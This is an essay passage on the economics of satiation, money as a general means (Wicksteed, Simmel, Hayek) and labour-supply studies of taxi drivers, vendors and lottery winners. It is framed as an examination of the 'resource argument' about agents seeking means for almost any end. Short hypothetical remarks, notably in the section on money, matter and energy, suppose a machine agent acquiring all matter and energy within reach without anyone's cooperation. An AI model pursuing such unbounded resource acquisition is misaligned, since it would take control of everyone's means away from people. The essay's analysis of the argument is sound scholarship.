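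Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, points to applications in which there is a natural limit on what anyone can have. One is dividing up chances to receive an object that can't be split, such as a place in a class. McLennan (2020), in *Efficient Disposal Equilibria of Pseudomarkets*, retells an example of this kind from Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser.

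Three students are sharing one seat in a morning class and two in an afternoon class. Two of them prefer the morning and the third prefers the afternoon. Each starts with a one-third chance of a morning seat and a two-thirds chance of an afternoon seat. They can trade these chances at market prices, but each student's chances must add up to one. If morning chances cost more than afternoon chances, the two who prefer the morning can't afford to improve on what they have. The third trades his morning chance for a guaranteed afternoon seat and has no use for the money left over. Together the students then want 2⅓ afternoon seats, but there are only two. If morning chances don't cost more, the two who prefer the morning each demand the only morning seat.

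Mas-Colell's solution, as McLennan describes it, is to give the unspent income of satiated consumers to those who still want more. If the two students who prefer the morning share the third student's leftover money equally, each can swap another one-sixth chance of an afternoon seat for the same chance of a morning seat. Each then has a one-half chance of either class, the third student is sure of the afternoon, and the chances for each class add up to its number of seats.

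Allouch and Le Van object in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers* (2008) that somebody has to collect and distribute the dividends, which is costly and hard to reconcile with the idea of a decentralized market. They show that markets can often do without dividends if each satiated consumer would be equally happy with some bundle beyond what trade could provide. Won and Yannelis found another condition under which an ordinary equilibrium exists, and the investors in their example meet it.

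The *first welfare theorem*, which says that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, can also fail when people are satiated. Suppose that bread is the only good. A hermit has three loaves, wants one, and doesn't care whether he has more. His neighbour has one loaf and always wants more. If the hermit keeps all three, he can't do any better, his neighbour can't afford any more, and supply equals demand, so this is a competitive equilibrium. But it isn't Pareto efficient, because moving two loaves to the neighbour would help him without hurting the hermit.

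The usual proof of the theorem rules out this case on the grounds that a consumer who would be just as happy with something cheaper could use the savings to become better off, but the hermit has no use for the savings. A weaker result still holds, because no change could make both men better off. McLennan restores full efficiency by requiring consumers to choose the cheapest of the bundles they like equally well, so the hermit would take only one loaf. Without such a rule, a satiated agent has no reason to give up what it doesn't need, even though it has no reason to acquire more.

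### Always more, but how much more?

Non-satiation concerns only the order of an agent's preferences, so it allows marginal value to fall towards zero, as the student's did. Utility can even keep rising without ever reaching a fixed limit. For example, if an agent's utility from a budget of £*m* is *m*/(1 + *m*), £99 gives it a utility of 0.99, and any additional money, however much, adds less than 0.01.

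Barten and Böhm note that any rescaling that preserves the order of the utilities describes the same choices between bundles, but their sizes matter once getting more money takes effort. If the effort of getting any more lowered this agent's utility by 0.01, it would stop at £99, however much more it could get.

The assumption also doesn't imply that people love money for itself, because in economic theory the consumer's utility depends only on goods. If every price and the budget doubled, this consumer would buy exactly the same bundle as before, while Robbins's miser would enjoy the extra coins.

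People who always want more may choose to work less as their wages rise. Suppose a worker with *c* worth of goods and *l* hours of leisure a day has utility −1/*c* − 1/*l*. More of either is always better for him, so his preferences are strongly monotone. If he can choose his hours, he works twelve hours a day at a wage of 1 per hour, eight at a wage of 4, and six at a wage of 9. His consumption still rises from 12 to 32 and then to 54, so he takes some of the benefit of higher wages as goods and some as free time.

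This worker still follows the rule that a non-satiated consumer spends everything. At a wage of 9, his twenty-four hours are worth 216. He spends 54 on goods and, in effect, buys eighteen hours of leisure with the other 162. Arrow and Debreu treated labour in much the same way, as a negative quantity in the consumer's bundle. They cited Robbins for the point that people may offer either more or less labour as wages change.

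### Limits on what an agent can have

Any agent with continuous preferences over a closed and bounded set of outcomes must have a satiation point, whatever it wants. Preferences are *continuous* if a utility function without sudden jumps can represent them. A set is *bounded* if there is a limit to every amount in it, and *closed* if it includes every point that its members approach.

1. Take a sequence of outcomes whose utilities climb as high as utilities in the set can go.
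2. Because the set is bounded, infinitely many of these outcomes crowd around some point.
3. Because the set is closed, that point is itself a possible outcome.
4. Because utility has no jumps, its value at that point must match the level that the sequence was climbing towards.
5. No outcome in the set is better, so no nearby outcome is better, and local non-satiation fails there.

If any of the conditions is missing, the agent may never be satisfied. An agent that values a good for its own sake, with no limit on how much it can have, always wants more. Border's example is a consumer who can have any amount below 1 but not 1 itself, and so can always do slightly better. In Jehle's example, the utility of the agent that dislikes both goods jumps to −1 when it owns nothing, so it always wants to own less but still own something.

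Economists also use this theorem in the theory of demand. When all prices are positive, the set of bundles a consumer can afford is closed and bounded, which guarantees a best one to buy. To assume non-satiation as well, economists must let the set of conceivable bundles extend without limit. Allouch and Le Van doubt that this is realistic, since people have limited time to consume. Won and Yannelis describe satiation as more or less the rule when the set of choices is closed and bounded.

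But this doesn't show that such agents would stop early. Suppose an agent can have anything from 0 to 100 units of a resource and its utility is the amount it has. Its satiation point is 100, so it will be satisfied only when it has everything. The housekeeper with the ideal of (4, 3) would stop spending at 7 even if she had 100. Both agents violate local non-satiation, but the first would behave as the resource argument predicts. The practical question for people, and for machines with satiable goals, is whether they would have enough before they ran out of things to acquire.

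## Money as a means to almost any end

The theorem that a larger budget never hurts assumes a market where money buys every good. Wicksteed explained why this is roughly true for people who trade with one another. His explanation also shows why money comes close to meeting the third premise of the resource argument, that some means serve almost any end.

### Serving other people's purposes

Few people can reach their ends using only what they own and what they can do. A carpenter's skills don't get him to another city, and a mathematician's don't feed hungry children. But the carpenter can make a table for someone who wants one and spend the payment on a train ticket. Wicksteed wrote that people use exchange to turn "the things I have and the things I can" into the things they want.

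People can trade without sharing each other's purposes, or even knowing what they are. Wicksteed described a society that campaigns for some religious or social cause. Its members can write the pamphlets, and one of them may lend a room, but they still have to buy paper from people who have never heard of the cause. The postman who delivers their circulars also delivers their opponents'. Even if a supporter prints the pamphlets for free, he probably bought his type from someone who doesn't share his beliefs. So the society will ask for subscriptions, whatever its cause.

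Wicksteed argued that people in business need not act selfishly, as many economists of his time assumed they did. His example was the apostle Paul, who made tents in Corinth so that he would not be a burden to the churches. Paul wasn't working for his own benefit, but he didn't need to care what his customers did with their tents either. Wicksteed called this attitude *non-tuism*, from *tu*, the Latin for "you". A transaction is purely economic on one person's side if that person isn't entering into it for the other party's sake, though it may be for anyone else's.

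Unselfish people can be hard bargainers. Wicksteed noticed that trustees often concede less when acting for an estate than when acting for themselves. A man can sell his own horse cheaply to a buyer he likes, but a trustee should not be generous with a ward's money. Knowing that an agent is unselfish therefore reveals little about whether it will seek money, or how aggressively.

### What a saint and a miser have in common

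Wicksteed wrote that a man "can be neither a saint, nor a lover, nor a poet" without having eaten fairly recently. He agreed with the common saying that money can't buy friendship or a happy home, but added that people can't have these things without money either. Couples put off marrying because they can't afford it. Dickens's Doctor Marigold thought that many couples who live peacefully in a house would end up in the divorce court if they had to live in a cart.

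The saint, the lover and the poet need money here because they all have to eat, and bread alone would meet that need, whether or not money could be exchanged for almost anything else. A prerequisite like food gives nearly every human being a reason to get enough, but no reason to get more. That reason also depends on the kind of agent, since one that doesn't eat would need something else. Exchangeability, by contrast, gives an agent a reason to keep seeking money as long as it can advance any of the agent's ends.

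If someone offers a day's paid work to Paul and to a miser, who wants money for its own sake, both may well accept. Once Paul has earned his keep he can go back to preaching, while the miser will ask for another day's work. The premise that money serves almost any end helps predict that both will accept the first day's work, but how many days each works depends on whether his wants run out and what else he could do with the time.

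### The purest tool

The German philosopher and sociologist Georg Simmel reached a similar view of money by thinking about tools. *The Philosophy of Money* (Simmel, 1978), first published in German in 1900, begins with purposeful action. If someone wants D and can't produce it directly, but knows that A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, she can get D by doing A. A god would need no such chain, because whatever a god willed would already be so, but people do, and they can reach more ends with long chains than with short ones.

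A tool is an extra link that people make for such chains. Simmel pointed out that a tool remains after its first use and can then serve purposes its makers never intended, as when a dynasty turns an army raised against foreign enemies on its opponents at home. Most tools still suit some purposes much better than others, as a spade suits digging. Simmel called money the purest form of the tool because a coin is not made for any particular purchase. He compared changing goods into money to using a dynamo to change the power of water or wind into another form.

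He also wrote that the value of a sum of money equals the value of any one thing it could buy plus the value of being free to choose among all the others. This can't be right for a buyer who already knows what she wants most, because the option of buying something worse adds nothing. Freedom to choose is valuable when the owner may later learn something that changes the best choice.

Simmel's remarks about time fit this case better. A man who trades fish for furs in summer gives up food he could eat now, before it spoils, for clothing that will keep until he needs it in winter. Money is equally useful in both seasons, so its owner can put off deciding what to buy.

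### A railway pass or £100

Suppose three people have unrelated ends. A cook runs free dinners for hungry children, a scholar collates Syriac manuscripts in a distant library, and an amateur sailor wants to repair his boat. Someone offers each of them either £100 in cash or a railway pass that costs £100 and can't be resold. The table shows what the pass is worth to each person, measured as the amount of money that would do them as much good if spent on other things.

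| Person | Worth of the pass | Best use of £100 | Worth of the cash | Gain from taking cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | £30 | Food | £100 | £70 |
| Scholar | £180 | The pass | £180 | £0 |
| Sailor | £0 | Rope and canvas | £100 | £100 |

Cash is at least as good as the pass for all three, because anyone who wants the pass can buy it. A giver who knows nothing about their ends should therefore offer cash.

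The scholar does better with the pass than with cash if he can't easily buy one. If the railway has sold out, or raises the price to £190 before he reaches the ticket office, he has to spend his £100 on other things and is £80 worse off than if he had taken the pass. Even a tedious queue might make the pass slightly better for him. Cash has a large advantage only over goods that are hard to sell. If people could resell passes for £95, the cook and the sailor would lose only £5 each by accepting one.

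Now suppose the library hasn't decided whether to admit the scholar, and the chances are even. The pass is worth £180 to him if he gets in and nothing if he doesn't, or £90 on average. If he takes the cash and spends it at once on other things, he gets £100 worth of good from it. But if he keeps the cash until the library replies, he can buy the pass if it admits him and something else if it doesn't. On average, this is worth

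½ × £180 + ½ × £100 = £140.

Waiting is therefore worth £40 more to him than the better of his two immediate choices, because it lets him choose later. That extra value disappears if the library has already replied, or if the railway stops selling passes before the reply arrives.

### Money with only one use

Suppose instead that the sailor owes £100 in rent and will lose his room tomorrow if he can't pay. He will take the cash gladly, but he has no real choice about how to use it. Simmel thought the poor are usually in this position. Their income covers only basic needs, so its use is settled before it arrives, and money is hardly a general means for them.

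Money can still be worth a great deal. Wicksteed retold a story about the writer William Cobbett, who as a hungry private soldier managed to save a halfpenny to buy a red herring in the morning. He discovered at bedtime that he had lost it, and cried like a child. The coin mattered much more to him than it would have to a rich man, but only because he could have bought the herring with it.

Simmel argued that as income rises, freedom of choice makes up a growing share of the value of each extra unit, until income is quite high. He seems to have thought that this makes later units more valuable, which is hard to reconcile with falling marginal value. But the share can grow while the unit's total value shrinks. On some scale, the first £100 of the month might be worth 1,000 to the sailor, all of it because of the rent, and the tenth £100 only 60, with 20 of that coming from his freedom to wait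 and choose.

Rich people also gain from money they don't spend. Simmel noted that the German word for a fortune, *Vermögen*, also means the ability to do something, and he thought a rich man has influence through what he could do as well as what he does. Shopkeepers serve him more reliably and charge him less, and even people who will never profit from his wealth defer to him. Where public offices carried no salary, only the well-off could hold them.

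Part of the explanation is that a seller usually wants the sale more than the buyer wants that particular purchase, and the less eager party in any relationship can hold out for better terms. This gives people a reason to want more money than they will ever spend. Although the housekeeper's ideal bundle cost only 7, the other 3 might help her get better terms from her grocer if the grocer knew she had it.

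An agent can also make enemies by holding uncommitted money. According to Simmel, during the struggle between the Habsburgs and the French monarchy, every side mistrusted great bankers such as the Fuggers, even when it had borrowed vast sums from them. A banker who had financed one side could finance the other next. An agent that stockpiles a general means may face the same suspicion, which is one disadvantage of acquiring it.

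### Controlling the means to all ends

The economist Friedrich Hayek used the fact that economic means serve almost any end to argue against central planning. Some supporters of planning had promised that it would govern only economic life and leave people free in more important matters. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) replied that economic life can't be separated from the rest, because nobody except a miser has purely economic ends. The so-called economic motive, he wrote, is mostly a "desire for power to achieve unspecified ends". He cited Robbins on this point, who had edited a later edition of Wicksteed's *The Common Sense of Political Economy*.

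Hayek thought that economic matters seem unimportant only because people with money can choose what to give up when they suffer a loss. A scholar who loses £100 in cash can give up whatever he values least, but if he loses his library pass and can't buy another, he can no longer use the library. Similarly, if employers paid workers in housing, travel or public honours instead of money, whoever set the reward would also choose how the worker would enjoy it.

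Hayek concluded that "whoever controls all economic activity controls the means for all our ends". Even the most important ends compete for these means. He pointed out that a society could prevent all deaths in motor accidents by giving up cars, but people accept some risk to life for convenience.

The argument depends on the word "all". A customer refused by one seller can usually go to another, and Hayek thought that private property protects freedom because many independent people own it. He also allowed that heavy regulation in earlier centuries had left people fairly free, since they lived largely on what they produced themselves. He had made the same claim about control in 1939. In *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, the blogger DBx (2022) comments on that version and treats it as a matter of degree, so that the more resources a state allocates, the more it controls the ends people can pursue.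 This doesn't always follow, because a state that owns half the bakeries has little power over people who can buy bread from the other half.

Hayek went too far in adding that the controller must also determine "what men should believe and strive for". A planner can stop the scholar from collating manuscripts by denying him paper, but can't stop him from wanting to.

Hayek wrote that money gives a poor man an astounding range of choice, but he was comparing him with earlier generations and with workers paid in kind. Simmel was comparing the poor man with the rich, so their views of the poor are compatible. The sailor who has to pay his rent is better off with £100 than with a railway pass, but he still has much less choice than someone who doesn't have to worry about rent.

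### Where money fails

Money is useless to an agent if nobody will accept it. Robinson Crusoe had no use for a chest of coins until a ship came. Simmel mentioned boycotts, cartels and owners who refuse on principle to sell as exceptions to the power of money. He thought that power came from social institutions rather than from the coin. His example was Roman law, which required people to accept official coins at face value, whatever metal they contained, but treated other coins as ordinary goods. In *Money as Medium and Tool*, Coeckelbergh (2015) notes that anthropologists and others have challenged the idea that money grew out of barter and traced it instead to debts and gifts, but money depends on relations between people on either account.

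Money can't buy some ends, and Wicksteed thought it couldn't buy anything people ultimately want, because they want experiences and can buy only things that may produce them. Someone who buys a concert ticket, for example, may not enjoy the concert. On this view, money makes an agent more likely to reach its ends but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The premise says "almost any end" because having or spending money would defeat some ends. A chess player who wants to prove that she is the best can't do it by bribing her opponents to lose. An ascetic who wants to own nothing has a reason to refuse money altogether, although someone still has to pay for his food.

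### When the means becomes the end

Wicksteed warned that people who urgently need some money tend to keep treating it as urgent after they have enough. Getting more then takes time from things they would enjoy directly, and he thought a person could easily own so many houses that they had no home. He cited Aristotle, who said that a tool must always be of limited size and that only a man with no definite ends wants to accumulate means without limit.

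Aristotle was right about goals that can be fully satisfied, but a goal can be definite without being limited. A cook who wants to feed as many hungry children as possible can use more money as long as any child anywhere is hungry.

Uncertainty about future wants is a weaker reason for hoarding than it may seem. The scholar gained £40 by keeping his options open, but he needed only £100 to do it, and a million pounds would not have made that particular choice more valuable.

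Simmel called money the most extreme example of a means that turns into an end. As Coeckelbergh explains his view, people come to value money for itself because it is such a pure means. An unspent coin doesn't remind its owner of any particular thing he has failed to buy, whereas a spade he never uses is an obvious reminder that he hasn't dug. Money also can't disappoint him the way a concert might.

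Someone who is only concentrating on a deal can seem to have undergone this change of ends. Wicksteed compared a man striking a bargain to a man playing chess, who thinks about his next move and not about his family, his church or himself. While he bargains, the man seems to want only to win, but he may be earning the money for a famine fund. To find out whether money has become his end, an observer would have to see what he does when more of it can no longer help with anything else. Experiments on "overearning", in which volunteers keep working for rewards they can't use, suggest that misers aren't the only people who keep earning past that point.

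A miser seeks money because having it is his end, so misers don't support the argument that agents with almost any end will seek resources *as a means* to that end. Wicksteed made a similar complaint about the textbook Economic Man. He wrote that to suppose such a man desires only wealth is to imagine someone who collects tools and never wants to make anything with them.

### Money, matter and energy

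Writers who apply the resource argument to machines usually replace money with matter and energy. Simmel's comparison with the dynamo suggests why, since energy, like money, can change form and serve many purposes. But money is a claim on other people and works only if they honour it, whereas matter and energy work without anyone's consent. The owner of a woodpile may try to stop a stranger from taking a log, but the log will burn just as well for the stranger.

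Money is a general means because it can buy the use of other people's varied skills. A carpenter can pay to cross a country by train without knowing how an engine works. Someone with a heap of iron ore has to know how to smelt it, or pay a person who does. Simmel said that people can use only the links in a causal chain that they know about. How many ends an agent can serve with matter and energy therefore depends on its knowledge and equipment, and a primitive agent might be able to do very little with them.

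Giving everyone more money doesn't necessarily make everyone wealthier, because prices may rise to match. But if everyone has twice as much usable energy, they can heat more houses. Simmel reported that chiefs and rich men easily lost their power where people used shell money that anyone could produce.

It also makes little sense to try to acquire all the money there is. Money can buy only what other people have to sell, and if one agent collected every coin in a country and kept them, everyone else would start using something else as money. Simmel made a related point when he wrote that a choice between all goods and all money would reveal that money has no value in itself. In this respect the case for unlimited acquisition is stronger for physical resources, because an agent that acquired all the matter and energy within reach would hold the means to everyone's ends, like Hayek's central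 planner, and could use them without anybody's cooperation.

People who earn money in a market have to provide something that others want, or at least persuade them that they want it. Wicksteed didn't think this made markets good, and gave weapons and fraudulent companies as examples of what people supply to one another. But the need to find buyers gives even an indifferent seller a reason to pay attention to other people's purposes. Even if Paul didn't care about his customers, he had to make tents they would buy. An agent that could dig up or generate everything it needed would lack even that reason to be useful to anyone.

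## Taxi drivers, lottery winners and the choice to work less

Most people get money by working, which takes time they could use for other things. Robbins studied this exchange in *On the Elasticity of Demand for Income in Terms of Effort*, an article first published in 1930, two years before his definition of economics. He treated income as something a worker buys with effort. Earning $100 takes ten hours at a wage of $10 an hour, but only five at $20. A raise is therefore a cut in the price of income, and people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

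But a worker whose wage rises can earn more without working longer. Suppose a man works ten hours a day for $100, and his wage then doubles to $20 an hour. If he now wants $240 a day, he will work twelve hours. If he wants $200, he will still work ten, and if he wants $160, he will work only eight. His *elasticity of demand for income* is the percentage by which the income he wants rises when the effort needed to earn each dollar falls by 1%. A raise makes him work more if this elasticity is greater than one and less if it is smaller than one, and economic theory doesn't determine which is the case.

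### Two effects of a raise

A raise encourages people to work more, because an hour off now means giving up more pay (the *substitution effect*). It also makes them richer, which encourages them to work less, because people usually take some of any extra wealth as free time (the *income effect*). Falgueras‐Sorauren (2010), in *New Lights on the Robbinsian Theory of Work Supply*, credits Robbins's article with the first use of the two effects to explain how much people work.

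Both effects appear in the earlier example of the man with utility −1/*c* − 1/*l*, who cut his day from twelve hours to eight when his wage rose from 1 to 4. To separate them, we can imagine that his employer raises the wage to 4 but also charges him a fixed fee of 36 a day. If he still works twelve hours, he earns 48 and has 12 left for goods after the fee, the same as before the raise. The fee cancels his gain in wealth, so any change in his hours must come from the higher price of leisure.

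| Terms of work | Hours of work | Hours of leisure | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wage of 4, with a daily fee of 36 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Wage of 4, no fee | 8 | 16 | 32 |

With the fee, he works two hours longer than before. Once the employer drops the fee, he works six hours less, so the income effect outweighs the substitution effect.

The balance between the effects depends on how long the raise lasts. If fares are high for a single afternoon, a taxi driver is hardly any richer over his lifetime, so the income effect is tiny and standard theory predicts that he will work longer. A permanent raise makes him much richer, so the income effect is larger. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, cites a study by Orley Ashenfelter, Kirk Doran and Bruce Schaller of two permanent increases in New York taxi fares. They estimated a *wage elasticity* of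 −0.2, meaning that drivers worked about 0.2% less for each 1% rise in pay. That result fits standard theory, which would have much more difficulty explaining why a driver worked less on a single unusually good day.

### A target of $200 a day

In 1997 Colin Camerer and three co-authors reported that New York taxi drivers did just that. Drivers are good subjects to study because they choose when to stop. A typical driver leases a cab for a twelve-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, and keeps all the fares.

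Camerer and his co-authors used the paper sheets on which drivers recorded their trips. The sheets covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers from 1994, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers from 1990, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers from 1988. In their simplest comparisons of hours with average hourly earnings, the wage elasticity was between −0.19 and −0.62. When they used other drivers' earnings to estimate how well each day paid, it was close to zero in the 1994 sample but between −0.93 and −1.31 in the other two.

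We would expect an elasticity of −1 from drivers who stop when they have earned a fixed amount. For example, a driver with a target of $200 works ten hours when he can make $20 an hour and eight hours when he can make $25. The table compares his plan with two others over four days, two at each wage.

| Plan | Hours on each $20 day | Hours on each $25 day | Total hours | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
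| Stop at $200 | 10 | 8 | 36 | $800 |
| Same hours every day | 9 | 9 | 36 | $810 |
| Work longer on good days | 8 | 10 | 36 | $820 |

He would make $20 more in the same number of hours by working longer on good days. He wouldn't be any more tired, since either way he works two ten-hour days and two eight-hour days. Unless it matters to him which day he gets the money, he has no reason to prefer the target.

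Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya and found that many aimed to earn the cash they needed that day. Dupas and Robinson suggest that this rule also helps with self-control, because people in a tiring job are tempted to go home early. A driver who would otherwise quit after six hours might be better off following the rule, even if it costs him $20 every four days.

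Camerer and his co-authors explained the target by *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Farber's version of the idea can be put into numbers. Suppose that a driver earns *Y* in *h* hours, and that a dollar below his target is worth 2.25 times as much to him as a dollar above it, which is within the range that laboratory experiments suggest. His utility is

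2.25(*Y* − 200) − 1.82*h*² if he earns less than $200, and

(*Y* − 200) − 1.82*h*² if he earns $200 or more.

After ten hours of driving, the effort of working a little longer is a burden of about 36 per hour to the driver. At a wage of $20, an hour's pay is worth 45 to him while he is still short of his target, so he keeps going. Once he reaches it, an hour's pay is worth only 20 to him, so he stops.

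| Wage | Hours | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 9.9 | $158 |
| $20 | 10.0 | $200 |
| $25 | 8.0 | $200 |
| $30 | 8.2 | $247 |

The driver stops at exactly $200 for any wage between about $18 and $27. On a very bad day he gives up before he reaches the target, and on a very good one he keeps driving after he reaches it. He does maximize a utility function, but it is an odd one, because how much a dollar earned on Tuesday is worth to him depends on what else he earned that day.

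Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people judge their earnings against what they expected to earn, so a driver who knows that Friday nights are busy will set a higher target for Friday. The target can lead him to stop early only if he earns money faster than he expected. Farber calculated that only about an eighth of the variation in drivers' hourly earnings was unexpected, so even if the theory is right, targets can explain only a small part of when taxi drivers work.

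### When an eight-hour day looks like ten

Researchers usually calculate a driver's wage by dividing his earnings by his hours, so a mistake about the hours also produces a mistake about the wage. Suppose a driver makes $200 in eight hours of work every day, but on some days he also takes a two-hour lunch break that his trip sheet doesn't show. On those days he seems to have worked ten hours at $20 an hour, and on the others eight hours at $25. His records look like those of a driver with a $200 target, although his actual hours and wage never changed. Economists call this problem *division bias*.

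Camerer and his co-authors used other drivers' earnings to address division bias. But *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) points out that this method doesn't deal with anything that affects all drivers' wages and their willingness to work on the same day. A snowstorm, for example, might raise earnings and also make drivers want to go home. Wages also vary within a day, so it may not make sense to give each day a single wage.

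In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber avoided the daily wage and studied how a driver's decision to stop after each trip depended on the hours he had worked and the money he had made so far. A driver with an income target should be more likely to stop once he has reached it. Farber found no statistically significant effect of money, but his sample was only a few hundred handwritten sheets and the estimate was imprecise. The data did not settle the argument, as Crawford and Meng later used them in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2011) to support a model in which drivers have targets for both income and hours.

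New York later required cabs to record every trip electronically, and Farber obtained the records for 2009 to 2013. He analysed about five million shifts by 8,802 randomly chosen drivers. When he compared each driver's good and bad days using the driver's own hourly earnings, the elasticity was −0.10. When he used the hourly earnings of a separate sample of drivers to measure how good each day was, the elasticity was 0.59. It was higher for night shifts (0.63) than for day shifts (0.37), perhaps because day drivers have to hand over the cab in the afternoon and can't easily stay out longer.

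The income-target theory should work best on days when pay is close to what drivers expected. Farber looked at days when the average wage was within about 1.8% of its expected level and still found an elasticity of hours with respect to the wage of 0.38, far from the −1 that the theory predicts.

Farber also tested the popular idea that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers reach their earnings targets early and go home. Cabs spent about 5% more time with passengers when it rained, but they travelled more slowly, so drivers earned no more per hour than usual and couldn't have reached their targets sooner. There were still about 7% fewer cabs on the street, which Farber attributed to drivers disliking the rain.

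New drivers responded less to good days than experienced ones. Their elasticity was about 0.3 in their second week and about 0.7 by their third year. Most of this rise seems to come from learning, because Farber found the same rise among drivers who stayed for more than 28 shifts. Some of it may have come from drivers who ignored good days, earned too little and quit, since those who quit within twelve shifts had been unusually unresponsive. If people stop using targets as they learn how much income they lose by them, the targets were probably a mistake for them.

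When Farber estimated the elasticity separately for each regular driver, it was negative for about a quarter of the day drivers and a ninth of the night drivers, but almost never below −0.5. Thakral and Tô put these shares at a third and a seventh for the published version, Farber (2015). That version adds that a driver's chance of stopping depended strongly on how long he had worked and at best weakly on how much he had earned.

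### Does the last hour's money matter?

Thakral and Tô thought that researchers might have found a weak effect of income because they were looking for the wrong kind of target. They used data on every New York taxi trip in 2013, which gave them 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers, and separated each shift's earnings by hour.

After eight and a half hours, a typical driver had a 13.2% chance of stopping at the end of a trip. If he had made about $26 (10%) more than usual over the whole day, his chance of stopping rose to about 13.6%. If he had made that extra $26 in the eighth hour, it rose to about 14.6%. Extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference.

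A driver with a fixed target of $200 wouldn't behave like this, because for him a dollar from the morning counts as much as a dollar from the last hour. Thakral and Tô propose that a driver's target moves. When he makes more than he expected, he gets used to it, and his target rises by about 40% of the surprise within an hour and about 90% within four hours. On this account, drivers are loss averse only about recent surprises.

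*Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?* (Bessone and Pugliese, 2021) offers an explanation that doesn't involve income targets. Suppose 100 workers get a low rate of pay in the morning, 100 get a high rate, and half of each group slept badly. The tired workers on the low rate go home at noon, while those on the high rate think it worthwhile to stay until three. At three, half of the well-paid group leaves and nobody from the other group does. The workers who leave then seem to be quitting because they earned a lot in the morning, but they were tired all along and the high pay had kept them at work.

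Bessone and Pugliese tested this with 452 data-entry workers in Chennai, India, whose rate of pay varied at random during the day. With the usual method, workers appeared to quit sooner after earning more, and recent earnings appeared to matter most, as Thakral and Tô had found for taxi drivers. To remove the effect of tired workers staying on, Bessone and Pugliese compared only people who had just continued working at the lowest rate, since all of them must have been fairly keen to work. Among them, the effect of earlier earnings disappeared.

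Their method can't detect an effect of earnings from the period immediately before, where Thakral and Tô found the largest effect. But on some days a bonus kept nearly everyone at work until exactly five o'clock, so hardly anyone could drop out of the comparison. On those days, workers who had earned more didn't slow down or take longer breaks. This makes it doubtful that workers in the Chennai office had moving targets. Nobody has shown that tiredness also explains what the taxi drivers did.

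### Experiments with pay

Economists can avoid many of these problems by changing people's pay at random. In a 2007 study, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette temporarily raised the commission of bicycle messengers in Switzerland by 25%. The messengers worked longer in total but put in less effort per hour. Their overall response also depended on how loss averse they were, which Fehr and Goette measured by offering them small gambles. The results on hours support standard theory, while the results on effort support loss aversion, and both sides of the taxi debate cite the study.

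Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, offered market vendors in India an extra 10, 30 or 60 rupees an hour for two days. The vendors normally made about 10 rupees an hour, so even the smallest offer doubled their pay. They didn't change their hours on the first day, and on the second they worked only about ten minutes longer for each extra 10 rupees.

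Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, studied sellers of the magazine *Situation Sthlm* in Stockholm, who usually keep 40 kronor per copy. A staff member tossed a coin for each of 109 sellers to decide who would get an extra 10 kronor per copy on electronic sales of the October issue, and the sellers who got it sold more copies. The others knew that their bonus would come in November, so some may have put off work until then, which would exaggerate the difference. But the result is still hard to explain if sellers work towards a fixed income target, since the bonus would have let them reach it by selling fewer copies.

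Ekman and colleagues also applied the method of the early taxi studies to the magazine's past sales records and got a large negative elasticity, much of which they attribute to division bias. The same sellers tended to work more the day after a good day, though an economist with only the sales records might have concluded that they were target earners.

People also have to notice a change in pay before they can respond to it. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, recruited 1,632 people in Britain who do paid studies on the online platform Prolific, and asked them to pick out emojis from a grid. Their pay stayed on the screen throughout, and pay below what they had expected affected their effort about twice as much as pay above it. In their ordinary working week, they responded much less to unexpected changes in pay, and this asymmetry didn't appear. But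 people who could accurately remember what they had earned responded to changes in an ordinary week just as they did in the experiment.

The evidence is now strongly against the claim that most workers with flexible hours stop once they have earned a fixed daily sum. They usually work longer when pay is temporarily high, though sometimes only a little. Economists still disagree about whether loss aversion affects how hard people work, or when they stop after a surprisingly good hour.

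### Money without work

A windfall isolates the income effect, because it makes people richer without changing what they can earn in the next hour. Andersen and colleagues gave some of their vendors a large windfall by having a Westerner come to the market in the morning and pay 500 rupees, about a week's earnings, for a pack of betel nuts that normally sold for 17. The vendors stayed about as long as usual, although a vendor with a fixed daily target should have gone home.

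The vendors might have been hoping that the Westerner would come back. To check, the researchers hired local people to haggle with them, and they bargained as hard as vendors who had received nothing. Standard theory explains this easily, since a week's earnings is a small part of lifetime wealth. Thakral and Tô's moving target could explain it too, because the money came early enough for the vendors to get used to having it. In Kenya, Pascaline Dupas and co-authors found that bicycle-taxi drivers who won an average of a day's earnings in a lottery didn't detectably change how much they worked either.

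Larger windfalls do reduce work. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish lottery players, whose prizes were random. Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor less each year. The fall began immediately and lasted. It was larger for winners than for their spouses, which is hard to explain if couples treat all their money as shared.

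*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) found a larger response among lottery winners in the United States. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period, winners earned about 50 cents less from work before tax. They paid about 10 cents less in tax on their earnings, so they could spend about 60 cents more. Households with higher incomes cut their earnings by more.

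If a $1 million prize gives a household an extra $40,000 a year, the American estimate implies that the household will earn $20,000 a year less from work. That is 2% of the prize, nearly twice the Swedish figure. The comparison is rough because it depends on how quickly people spend the prize, but in both countries winners typically worked less but didn't stop working.

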